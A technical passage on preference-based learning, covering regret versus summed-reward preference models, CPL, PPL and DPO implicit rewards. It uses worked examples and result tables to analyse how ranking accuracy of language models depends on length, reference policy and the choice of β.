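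Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of preferences based on regret is enough to determine which policies are optimal, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes aren't. If each step gave the coffee robot a reward of 1 instead of -1, the difference in total reward between any two clips of equal length would stay the same, and so would every predicted preference, but the optimal policy would now be to never reach the table. Summed reward can also fail when judges make no errors. A gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability is worth taking, and one that wins 9 or loses 10 isn't, but error-free judges give the same preferences for both, ranking winning above abstaining and abstaining above losing. These proofs show that regret would be the more informative basis for people's answers, but only experiments can show whether people answer that way.

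### Evidence from a delivery game

Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. In the instructions, reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick road. After practising, each person judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers dropped people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

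Both models of preference used the game's true rewards and had one adjustable number, the scale of those rewards. On held-out answers, the summed-reward model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the answer people gave. The regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

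In a second test, using pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that summed reward omits something that affects people's preferences, but weaker evidence for the exact regret formula, since other formulas could also give credit for progress.

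Knox and colleagues fitted reward functions to the human answers. When there were few preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model, and with larger sets both always did. But the summed-reward model needed a second batch of clip pairs, which the researchers collected solely to help it. Without that batch, it had produced policies worse than random ones.

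The regret model assumes that people can recognise good actions when they see them, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true where people lack expertise. The players in their game knew the rewards and had driven the van themselves. The best route was deliberately hard to find, so the game tests the assumption to some extent, but people may find it harder to judge the finger movements of a robotic hand.

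### From regret to log-probabilities

To compute regret one needs the values $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which nobody has. Hejna and colleagues avoid them with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this objective chooses actions with probability

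$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The difference $Q^* - V^*$ is the optimal advantage $A^*$, which is the negative of regret for a single action. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $V^*$ is log(*e* + 1) = 1.31 for the robot that earns 1 by going slowly and 0 by going fast. The advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, the same split as among the 100 coffee viewers. Even the better action has a regret of 0.31, because the best policy is random. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, which has no bonus, the best action always has zero regret, so the delivery game tested a slightly different quantity.

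CPL puts $\alpha \log \pi^*$ in place of the advantage in the preference model and then puts the candidate policy in place of $\pi^*$. A segment's closeness to the candidate is the discounted sum of log-probabilities

$$\ell(\pi, \sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and the score is

$$S_{\text{CPL}}(\pi, D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\ell(\pi,\sigma_i^+) - \ell(\pi,\sigma_i^-))}}$$

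The same step with a reference policy yields the implicit reward of language models.

The score is therefore the average log-probability of the labels, assuming that the candidate is the judge's ideal policy. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used the same reasoning in 2012, but with a distance between trajectories instead of CPL's log-probabilities. The assumption always makes sense because Hejna and colleagues show that any policy is optimal for some reward, such as $\alpha \log \pi$.

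### What the recovery theorem assumes

Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, the policy with the highest score is the judge's optimal policy. Their proof sums over a segment's last action, a step that is exact only without discounting. A shorter argument works with discounting too. If two segments differ only in their last action, a policy can reproduce how often people choose each segment only if the probabilities it gives the two actions have the right ratio. Since probabilities add up to one, the right ratios for all actions in a state determine the policy there.

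The theorem holds only if the labels come from the logistic regret model with the same $\alpha$ and discount as the score, the comparisons cover all possible segments, and the class of policies contains the optimal one. "Optimal" here refers to the objective with the randomness bonus, so the recovered policy does not always take the single best action.

Under the same conditions, a suboptimal policy's score falls short of the optimal policy's by the average KL divergence between the judge's true preference probabilities and those the policy implies. With unlimited data, the score therefore ranks policies by how well they predict people's choices. This ranking can differ from a ranking by return, as in the coffee robot example.

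### Policies that the score cannot separate

With limited data, many policies can share the highest score. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with three actions, of which people have compared only the first two and split evenly. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit the answers perfectly, and both score −0.69. If the third action is dropping the cup, a robot that drops it four times out of five gets the same score as one that never does.

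The loss is convex in the log-probabilities but not strictly convex, so more than one set of log-probabilities can minimize it. Any change to the log-probabilities that preserves every margin $\ell(\pi,\sigma^+) - \ell(\pi,\sigma^-)$ also leaves the score unchanged. There are many such changes because recorded comparisons usually involve only a tiny share of the possible states and actions.

For finite data, Hejna and colleagues borrow DPPO's factor $\lambda$ and multiply the rejected segment's sum by it:

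$$S_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)}(\pi, D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\ell(\pi,\sigma_i^+) - \lambda\,\ell(\pi,\sigma_i^-))}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the robot that never drops the cup scores −0.88 and the other scores −1.43. As with DPPO, when two policies have equal margins, the correction gives the higher score to the one closer to the recordings.

### Gaussian policies and squared distances

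Many robot policies compute an average action $\mu(s)$ and add Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\eta^2$. Their log-probabilities are

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{\|a - \mu(s)\|^2}{2\eta^2} + \text{constant}$$

The constant cancels when two segments have equal length and $\lambda = 1$. If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the discounted sums of squared distances for the preferred and rejected segment, the score of one pair is

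$$-\log\Big(1 + \exp\Big[\frac{\alpha}{2\eta^2}\,(D^+ - D^-)\Big]\Big)$$

This has the same form as DPPO's score, except that it sums squared distances over the segment, while DPPO averages unsquared distances. In their robot-arm experiments, Hejna and colleagues compute the log-probability as the negative squared distance. So the regret model gives a reason for using a distance, but only for policies of this kind.

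Squaring the misses makes the score penalise one large miss more than several small ones with the same total. One miss by 2 and four misses by 0.5, which DPPO penalises equally, have sums of squares of 4 and 1.

Squaring can also make the score favour overshooting the preferred action when both recorded actions come from the same state. If viewers preferred a forward speed of 0.2 to one of 0.6, a robot that drives at 0.2 has $D^+ - D^- = 0 - 0.16 = -0.16$. A robot that reverses at a speed of 1 has a lower difference, 1.44 − 2.56 = −1.12, and so a higher score, whereas DPPO's plain score is the same for both. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best speed for this pair is still in reverse, at −0.2, whereas DPPO's corrected score is highest at 0.2. More comparisons and limits on the robot's speed can curb this overshooting. It arises because a Gaussian of fixed width can represent a strong preference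 between two actions only by moving its centre away from both, so the theorem's assumption about the class of policies fails.

The formula depends on $\alpha$ and $\eta^2$ only through their ratio, so choosing a noise level to score a deterministic policy also means choosing an $\alpha$.

### How α can reverse a ranking

If policy A has summed log-probability margins of 1 and 1 on two pairs, and policy B has 6 and −0.5, then A agrees with both labels, while B agrees strongly with the first and disagrees slightly with the second.

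| Policy | Margins | Total score, α = 1 | Total score, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | −0.63 | −1.29 |
| B | 6 and −0.5 | −0.98 | −1.16 |

The order of A and B switches at an $\alpha$ of about 0.59. When $\alpha$ is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so each pair contributes about $-0.69$ plus $\alpha/2$ times its margin. B then scores higher, because its margins sum to 5.5 and A's sum to 2. When $\alpha$ is large, the total comes mostly from pairs with negative margins, since pairs with positive margins contribute almost nothing.

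Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 also changes the ranking of the coffee robots. At $\alpha = 1$, the robot that goes slowly 95% of the time scores lowest of the three. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the robots that go slowly with probabilities 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 score −0.636, −0.664 and −0.703, which matches the order of their average rewards. The optimal probability of going slowly rises from 73% to 99.995%.

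In theory, $\alpha$ must match the size of the randomness bonus relative to the noise in people's answers, but in practice researchers tune it. Hejna and colleagues used 0.1 for the robot-arm tasks and 0.2 for D4RL, and on a drawer-opening task CPL generally trained well with all the values they tried. That result doesn't carry over to ranking finished policies, because a policy can adjust the size of its margins to suit $\alpha$ only during training. Clip length also matters, since a margin of 0.1 per step adds up to 6.4 over 64 steps without discounting.

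### Results of training with CPL

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking an object out of a bin. The recordings came from policies that succeeded in 16% to 60% of attempts. To compare segments without human raters, the researchers trained another policy until it always succeeded and used its value estimates to compute the regret of each 64-step segment. In the dense datasets they compared all pairs among 2,500 segments, and in the sparse ones they used each of 20,000 segments in only one comparison.

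With the sparse data, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. The main competitor was a reward model combined with IQL, the reinforcement learning algorithm that An and colleagues also used. When the policies worked from camera images, CPL won on four tasks with dense comparisons and was about level with sparse ones. It trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. Without images, its success rate across the six tasks averaged 67% with dense data and 68% with sparse data. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) reran the published code in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* and got 64% and 62%.

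These labels fit CPL's assumption by construction. They didn't necessarily make the competing method perform worse, because a reward model fitted to regret labels learns the advantage, which has the same optimal policy as the original reward. Still, the experiments only show how CPL performs if people judge by regret, not whether people judge that way.

To prepare the preference labels, Hejna and colleagues considered several ways of estimating the advantage. One was to multiply $\alpha$ by the log-probability under the policy that always succeeded. The methods are equivalent in theory but disagreed in practice, and the researchers chose one based on values and rewards. So even a policy that solves the task every time can have log-probabilities that don't reproduce regret, and it would receive a lower CPL score as a result.

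They used 100 or 500 human preference labels per D4RL dataset and, like An and colleagues, trained a predictor to label more pairs. The table shows normalised returns.

| Dataset | Simple reward model + IQL | Preference Transformer + IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
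| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly ahead on one dataset and far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the second dataset don't follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. They may be right, but labeling data by consistent rules is normal, and a score that depends on the regret model would have the same problem with such labels.

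### Taking account of who produced the data

Imagine a shortcut through a narrow gap. A skilled robot gets the coffee through, and a clumsy one enters the gap and then spills it. The decision to enter is the same in both recordings, but its consequences depend on which policy was in control. Cho and colleagues argue that CPL overlooks this, because the optimal advantage values each action as if the best policy took over afterwards. They define regret with the logging policy $\pi_{\text{log}}$, the policy that produced the segment:

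$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^{*}(s) - Q^{\pi_{\text{log}}}(s,a)$$

They prove that switching from the best policy's future to the logging policy's costs $\alpha$ times a discounted sum of KL divergences between the two policies over the states that follow. So the negative regret is $\alpha$ times the log-probability from CPL minus that sum. Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) approximates the sum by looking $L$ steps ahead in the recorded segment, which makes the closeness of a segment

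$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{log}}(\cdot \mid s_{t+l}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+l})\big)\Big]$$

A candidate therefore scores higher when it resembles the policies that produced the preferred segments and differs from those that produced the rejected ones. Without the look-ahead, the formula is the same as CPL's.

The new term requires the logging policy's probabilities, which old datasets often lack. When they are missing, Cho and colleagues assume that the logging policy was certain to take the recorded actions. The KL terms then become additional log-probabilities of recorded actions, and the formula becomes CPL with unequal weights. With a look-ahead of ten steps, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 1.5, and the eleventh and later ones 2, ignoring effects at the end of the segment.

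They compared the methods on new recordings of the same six Meta-World tasks, either from policies with a success rate of about 50% or from a mixture of policies with 20% and 50% success rates. These are the average success rates in per cent.

| Recordings | Imitating preferred segments | Reward model + IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill level, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
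| One skill level, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL has the best average throughout, and CPL does worse than imitating the preferred segments. On Hejna and colleagues' original recordings, however, PPL averaged 65% with dense comparisons and 63% with sparse ones, about the same as CPL, so much of the gap must come from the new setting. The new recordings include what the robot did after succeeding, which the earlier code had cut off, and Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier. Their settings also list no dropout, which is meant to reduce overfitting and had helped every method in the earlier study. They use the same $\alpha$ of 0.1 as Hejna and colleagues but a noise level $\eta$ of 0.22. If their code computes Gaussian log-probabilities in full, squared distances count ten times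 as much as in Hejna and colleagues' version.

Cho and colleagues set out to follow the earlier labelling procedure, which values the end of each clip as if the best policy continued from there. It is therefore unlikely that PPL leads because its account of regret better matches how the labels were made.

The most informative test withheld the identity of the logging policy from PPL. With recordings from one skill level, PPL did only slightly worse, so most of its lead over CPL on that data didn't depend on this information. With mixed recordings, PPL did substantially worse, which is the best evidence that the identity of the logging policy is useful. It also means that when someone ranks finished policies, a PPL score on mixed data is only as reliable as the records of where each segment came from.

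### Contrasting segments in a latent space

Some methods represent each segment by a vector and contrast these vectors instead of actions or probabilities. They train a policy that takes such a vector as an additional input, and look for a vector close to those of preferred segments and far from those of rejected ones. In offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), from 2023, the policy learns to reproduce a segment from its vector.

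Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first learn from unlabelled recordings a vector $B(s)$ for each state and a family of policies indexed by a vector $z$. They average $B$ over a segment to get $b$ and choose $z$ to minimise

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot b^+}}{e^{z \cdot b^+} + e^{z \cdot b^-}}$$

The method effectively has a reward model, although they present it as learning without one. They derive the loss from the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in $B$. Under the conditions they state, that reward is $z \cdot B(s)$, which assigns a number to every state. Because the loss scores a vector $z$, it can select a policy from this family but can't score one trained some other way.

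The main experiment used 16 simulated control tasks in four domains. The recordings came from agents that had explored without a task, and a program produced 2,000 preference pairs for each task by comparing summed rewards. Returns on these tasks go up to about 1,000.

| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | Search for z only | Search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 533 | 763 |
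| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 24 | 69 | 571 |

The Cheetah averages for OPPO and for the search alone differ from the printed ones, which don't match the results for the individual tasks.

The three methods differ in many ways besides their contrastive objective, especially in what they learn from the unlabelled recordings, so the table can't show which objective is best. A narrower comparison kept the pretrained vectors but replaced the contrastive loss with a reward model fitted beforehand. Average returns fell to 537 for Cheetah, 601 for Walker and 714 for Quadruped. Since the two losses are equivalent in theory when $B$ stays fixed, the contrastive loss probably does better because it lets the preferences change $B$ during fine-tuning.

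With human labels, the gap between DPPO and Yang and colleagues' method was much smaller. On the pen task, DPPO scored 76 and their method scored 70 with recordings of people. With recordings of a policy that imitated those people, DPPO scored 75 and their method scored 89. On a button-pressing task, DPPO succeeded 50% of the time and their method 71%. Recordings of competent behaviour again seem to suit DPPO better. None of these tests included CPL or PPL.

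## Which probabilities of a language model should be compared?

Agreement scores for language models use log-probabilities, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. A language model writes a response token by token, so the log-probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

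Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. CPL uses the same sum, with discounting. Counting how often the preferred response has the higher sum gives a result that depends on length, because nearly every extra token lowers the sum, and on what the model learned before preference training. Researchers have corrected for each effect, and the corrected scores can rank the same pair differently from the plain sum.

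### Three scores for the same pair

Raw ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response $y^+$ a higher probability than the other response $y^-$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use this definition and also report a length-normalised version, which compares the average log-probability per token, $\log \pi(y \mid x)/|y|$. Implicit-reward accuracy instead compares how far each log-probability lies above or below that of the reference policy:

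$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The constant $\beta$ is positive, so it changes the size of the implicit rewards but not their order.

Suppose a user asks how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, and people prefer a 25-token answer to a 20-token one.

| | Preferred answer | Other answer | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability | −50 | −46 | Other |
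| Policy's log-probability per token | −2.0 | −2.3 | Preferred |
| Reference policy's log-probability | −56 | −47 | Other |
| Policy minus reference | 6 | 1 | Preferred |

The raw comparison gets this pair wrong, while the length-normalised comparison and the implicit reward get it right. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and 0.1.

### Where the implicit reward comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of average reward minus a KL penalty, which for one prompt and a reward $r$ is

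$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Now define a policy $\pi_r$ that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

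$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_r(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. DPO puts the policy in training in place of $\pi_r$ and minimises

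$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The formula also applies to policies that weren't trained with DPO. As with CPL, any policy is optimal for some reward, in this case its own implicit reward. But the implicit reward is a good estimate of what people value only if training came close to the optimum and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

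### What the three comparisons measure

The raw comparison shows which of two exact texts the model would sample more often. In the example, it would produce the other answer about 55 times as often as the preferred one, since $e^4 \approx 55$. It would almost never produce either, because even the more probable text has a probability of about $10^{-20}$. If good advice can be worded in many ways and bad advice in few, a model can mostly give good advice even though each good wording is less probable than each bad one. Raw ranking accuracy therefore measures what the model would sample only for the exact texts in the dataset.

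Comparing total log-probabilities also strongly favours short texts. At an average of −2 per token, five extra tokens lower the log-probability by 10, which makes a response about 22,000 times less probable. The length-normalised comparison removes this direct effect. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) use the average log-probability per token as the training reward and argue that it matches the measure that guides generation. Beam search, which builds several candidate responses in parallel, often ranks them by this average, and some multiple-choice tests rank answers the same way.

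Chen and colleagues object that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. This is a good objection for a chatbot that samples its tokens in the ordinary way, because the frequency of each response is its raw probability. Length-normalised probabilities are more relevant if software uses them to choose among finished responses.

The average log-probability still depends on length. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between response length and average log-probability for a model trained with DPO, and 0.34 for one trained with SimPO. Longer responses tended to have higher averages, the opposite of the bias in the raw sum. In a dataset where people prefer longer responses, this can raise normalised accuracy even if the averages reflect nothing else about quality.

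The implicit reward measures the change from the reference policy to the current one. In the example, the preferred answer gained 6 in log-probability and the other gained 1, so training moved the policy in the right direction but did not make the preferred answer the more probable one. Such cases are common. Meng and colleagues found that when a DPO model ranked a training pair correctly by implicit reward, it ranked the pair incorrectly by average log-probability almost half the time.

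The reference policy has an implicit reward of zero for every response, so its accuracy depends only on how one counts ties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half, which gives the reference policy 50%. The example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a strictly higher reward, so a training run that starts at the reference would log 0%. The code calls this number "dpo_pair_accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for ranking accuracy. A rise in it during training shows that, on more pairs, the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. It doesn't show which response the policy assigns the higher probability.

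None of the three scores shows whether the policy still gives the recorded responses a reasonable probability. If both of the policy's log-probabilities in the example fell by 20, to −70 and −66, both answers would be about 500 million times less probable, but the raw margin and the implicit-reward margin would stay the same, and the normalised comparison would still favour the preferred answer. DPPO's factor $\lambda$ is meant to prevent this drift, which also occurs in practice. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) calls it likelihood displacement and tries to reduce it by keeping the implicit rewards closer to properly normalised ones.

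### Scores implied by other training objectives

Many training methods for language models differ in which of these quantities they compare. Meng and colleagues list the objectives of several methods, and each objective implies a score.

| Quantity compared | Training methods | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | SLiC-HF, CPO | −50 | −46 |
| Average log-probability | RRHF, SimPO, ORPO | −2.0 | −2.3 |
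| Sum of log-ratios to the reference | DPO, IPO, KTO | 6 | 1 |
| Average log-ratio to the reference | Length-normalised DPO | 0.24 | 0.05 |

ORPO compares odds, but these increase with the average log-probability, so both rank the responses in the same order. In training, SimPO also requires the preferred response to score higher by a set margin, but this margin does not affect a count of correctly ordered pairs.

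The average log-ratio combines both corrections. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses it because a margin between sums grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length. It sets $\beta$ to 5. For a response of 50 tokens, this is equivalent to the 0.1 common in DPO, because 5/50 = 0.1, but for a response of 500 tokens it has only a tenth of the effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also offers a version with average log-ratios, in which the token count includes the end-of-turn token if the sum includes the model's probability for it.

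Averaging over tokens can reverse the order of two implicit rewards. If the rewards sum to 6 for a 60-token response and 4 for a 20-token response, the longer response has the higher sum, but the shorter one has the higher average, at 0.2 per token compared with 0.1. So a report of a model's "reward accuracy" is incomplete unless it states whether the reward is a sum or an average.

### Ranking accuracies of models up to 2024

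Chen and colleagues measured raw and normalised accuracy for open models on six preference datasets, sampling 1,000 examples from each. Most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most of the datasets. The table shows three of the datasets: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers compared responses from an assistant; Alpaca Farm, in which several people rated each pair; and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from votes on Reddit. Each cell gives raw then normalised accuracy, in per cent.

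| Model | HH-RLHF | Alpaca Farm | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.0 / 49.9 | 40.2 / 50.2 | 23.9 / 40.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 / 52.1 | 42.1 / 53.0 | 23.8 / 44.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.2 / 52.0 | 40.2 / 53.4 | 23.1 / 43.9 |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2 / 49.5 | 41.5 / 54.5 | 23.5 / 43.9 |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5 / 50.9 | 42.1 / 54.3 | 23.4 / 42.5 |

Preference training made almost no difference to these numbers. Zephyr's figures before and after DPO differ by at most 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error of about 1.6 points for a single figure. More surprisingly, GPT-2, a far weaker model, has nearly the same raw accuracy as the others on every dataset. Response length probably explains this similarity. If people usually prefer the longer response and every model gives it a lower probability, all models make the same mistakes. On SHP, a rule that always picks the longer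 comment would probably beat every model in the table.

The one clear exception was a dataset of synthetic instructions, on which Zephyr after DPO had a raw accuracy of 80% and a normalised accuracy of 95%. Even GPT-2 reached 66% and 82%, so these pairs must be much easier. On UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four responses, Chen and colleagues counted a ranking as correct only if the whole order was right. Zephyr's ranking after DPO was correct 1.8% of the time with raw probabilities and 3.5% with normalised ones, while a random order would be correct 4.2% of the time if there were no ties.

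### What perfect training would achieve

A low ranking accuracy could mean that training failed, or that even perfect training would leave many pairs in the wrong order. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues worked out what a policy would do if it optimised the DPO objective perfectly. If a share $a$ of people prefer $y^+$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

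The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which this ratio exceeds one. In the coffee-stain example, the reference policy favours the second answer by 9 in log-probability. If three out of four people prefer the first answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferences shift the log-ratio by $\log 3 / 0.1 \approx 11$, which is enough to reverse the order. At $\beta = 1$ the shift is only 1.1, so the order stays wrong.

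If 62% of people prefer the first answer, the shift at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 5, which turns −9 into −4, the margin in the example. The policy there may therefore have learned people's preferences perfectly, but comparing its raw probabilities would still count this as an error. DPO trains the policy toward a compromise between the preferences and the reference policy, which can leave the preferred answer less probable than the other.

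Chen and colleagues calculated idealised accuracy on Alpaca Farm because it provides the share of raters who preferred each response, which the formula needs. They didn't know which $\beta$ each model's developers had used, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the median result. For Zephyr after DPO, the median idealised accuracy was 99% with raw probabilities and 98% with length normalisation. The measured accuracies were 42% and 54%, respectively.

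However, these idealised figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. Idealised accuracy is lowest at $\beta = 10$, where even a unanimous vote, which Chen and colleagues treat as 99.9%, multiplies the odds by only about 2. Zephyr ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly before DPO. For idealised accuracy to reach 90%, the lowest raw figure reported, most of the pairs it ranked incorrectly would have to be wrong by less than a factor of about 2. This is very unlikely for whole responses, whose probabilities can differ by a factor of thousands because of a few extra tokens. The measured accuracies of 42% and 54% don't depend on this calculation, but the size of the gap between actual and perfect training does.

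### Why the loss can fall without changing the order

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, Pythia ranked correctly less than 10% of the pairs that its reference policy had ranked wrongly. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because margins grew on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

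Their threshold theorem explains how this can happen. Let $c$ be the reference policy's log-ratio against the preferred response, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$, and let $m$ be the trained policy's log-ratio in its favour. The DPO loss for the pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(m + c)\big)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly if $m$ is at least 0, and since the loss falls as $m$ rises, this happens exactly when

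$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Training starts at the reference policy, where $m = -c$ and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for any $c$. Any loss below 0.69 means that the implicit reward favours the preferred response. The raw comparison favours it only when the loss is below a lower threshold, which is 0.31 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 10. In the coffee-stain example, $c$ is 9 and the threshold is 0.34, so at a loss of 0.47 the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the raw comparison does not.

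| Reference log-ratio against the preferred response | Loss at which the order flips | Weight of the pair in the update at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column comes from the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+))$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the implicit reward of $y^+$ rises above that of $y^-$. A pair with a large reference error thus loses most of its influence on training well before its raw order changes. If tokens have an average log-probability of −2, a preferred response that is 25 tokens longer than the rejected one is 50 behind in total log-probability. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones.

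They conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to producing high ranking accuracy. That is right for raw accuracy, but DPO wasn't derived to maximise raw accuracy. The theorem restates the loss formula and holds for any policy, so it doesn't show that training can't reach the threshold. Experiments such as the one with Pythia are needed to test that.

Other objectives have similar limits. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two log-ratios. If that margin is 5, the policy in the coffee-stain example has zero loss even though its raw order is wrong. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) study training on ranked lists of responses. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy's implicit rewards never reverse the true order. They guarantee the same for its probabilities only if $\beta \le \Delta / b$, where $\Delta$ is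 the gap in implicit reward between two responses and $b$ is how much the reference favours the worse one. In the example, the gap is 0.5 and the reference error is 9, so $\beta$ would have to be at most 0.056.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Haldar and colleagues also measured length-normalised accuracy before and after training. For each prompt, they collected five responses from different models or settings, ranked them with a reward model, and discarded the prompt if neighbouring responses in the ranking had similar rewards. This left a test set of 369 prompts and 3,690 pairs. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B ranked 67.9% of the pairs correctly, and four training methods raised this to between 68.5% and 70.0%. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 48.6% and reached between 51.9% and 56.6%.

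The 7B model's accuracy is much higher than Chen and colleagues' figures, but the model had nearly all of that accuracy before preference training. The pairs also differ. The weakest of the five response generators came last about 80% of the time before filtering, so many comparisons are probably easy, and a reward model labeled the pairs instead of people. Qwen models wrote four of the five responses, which may also have affected the probabilities. Haldar and colleagues report average log-probability, which is neither the implicit reward nor the raw probability, so the theorem about $\beta$ doesn't cover it.

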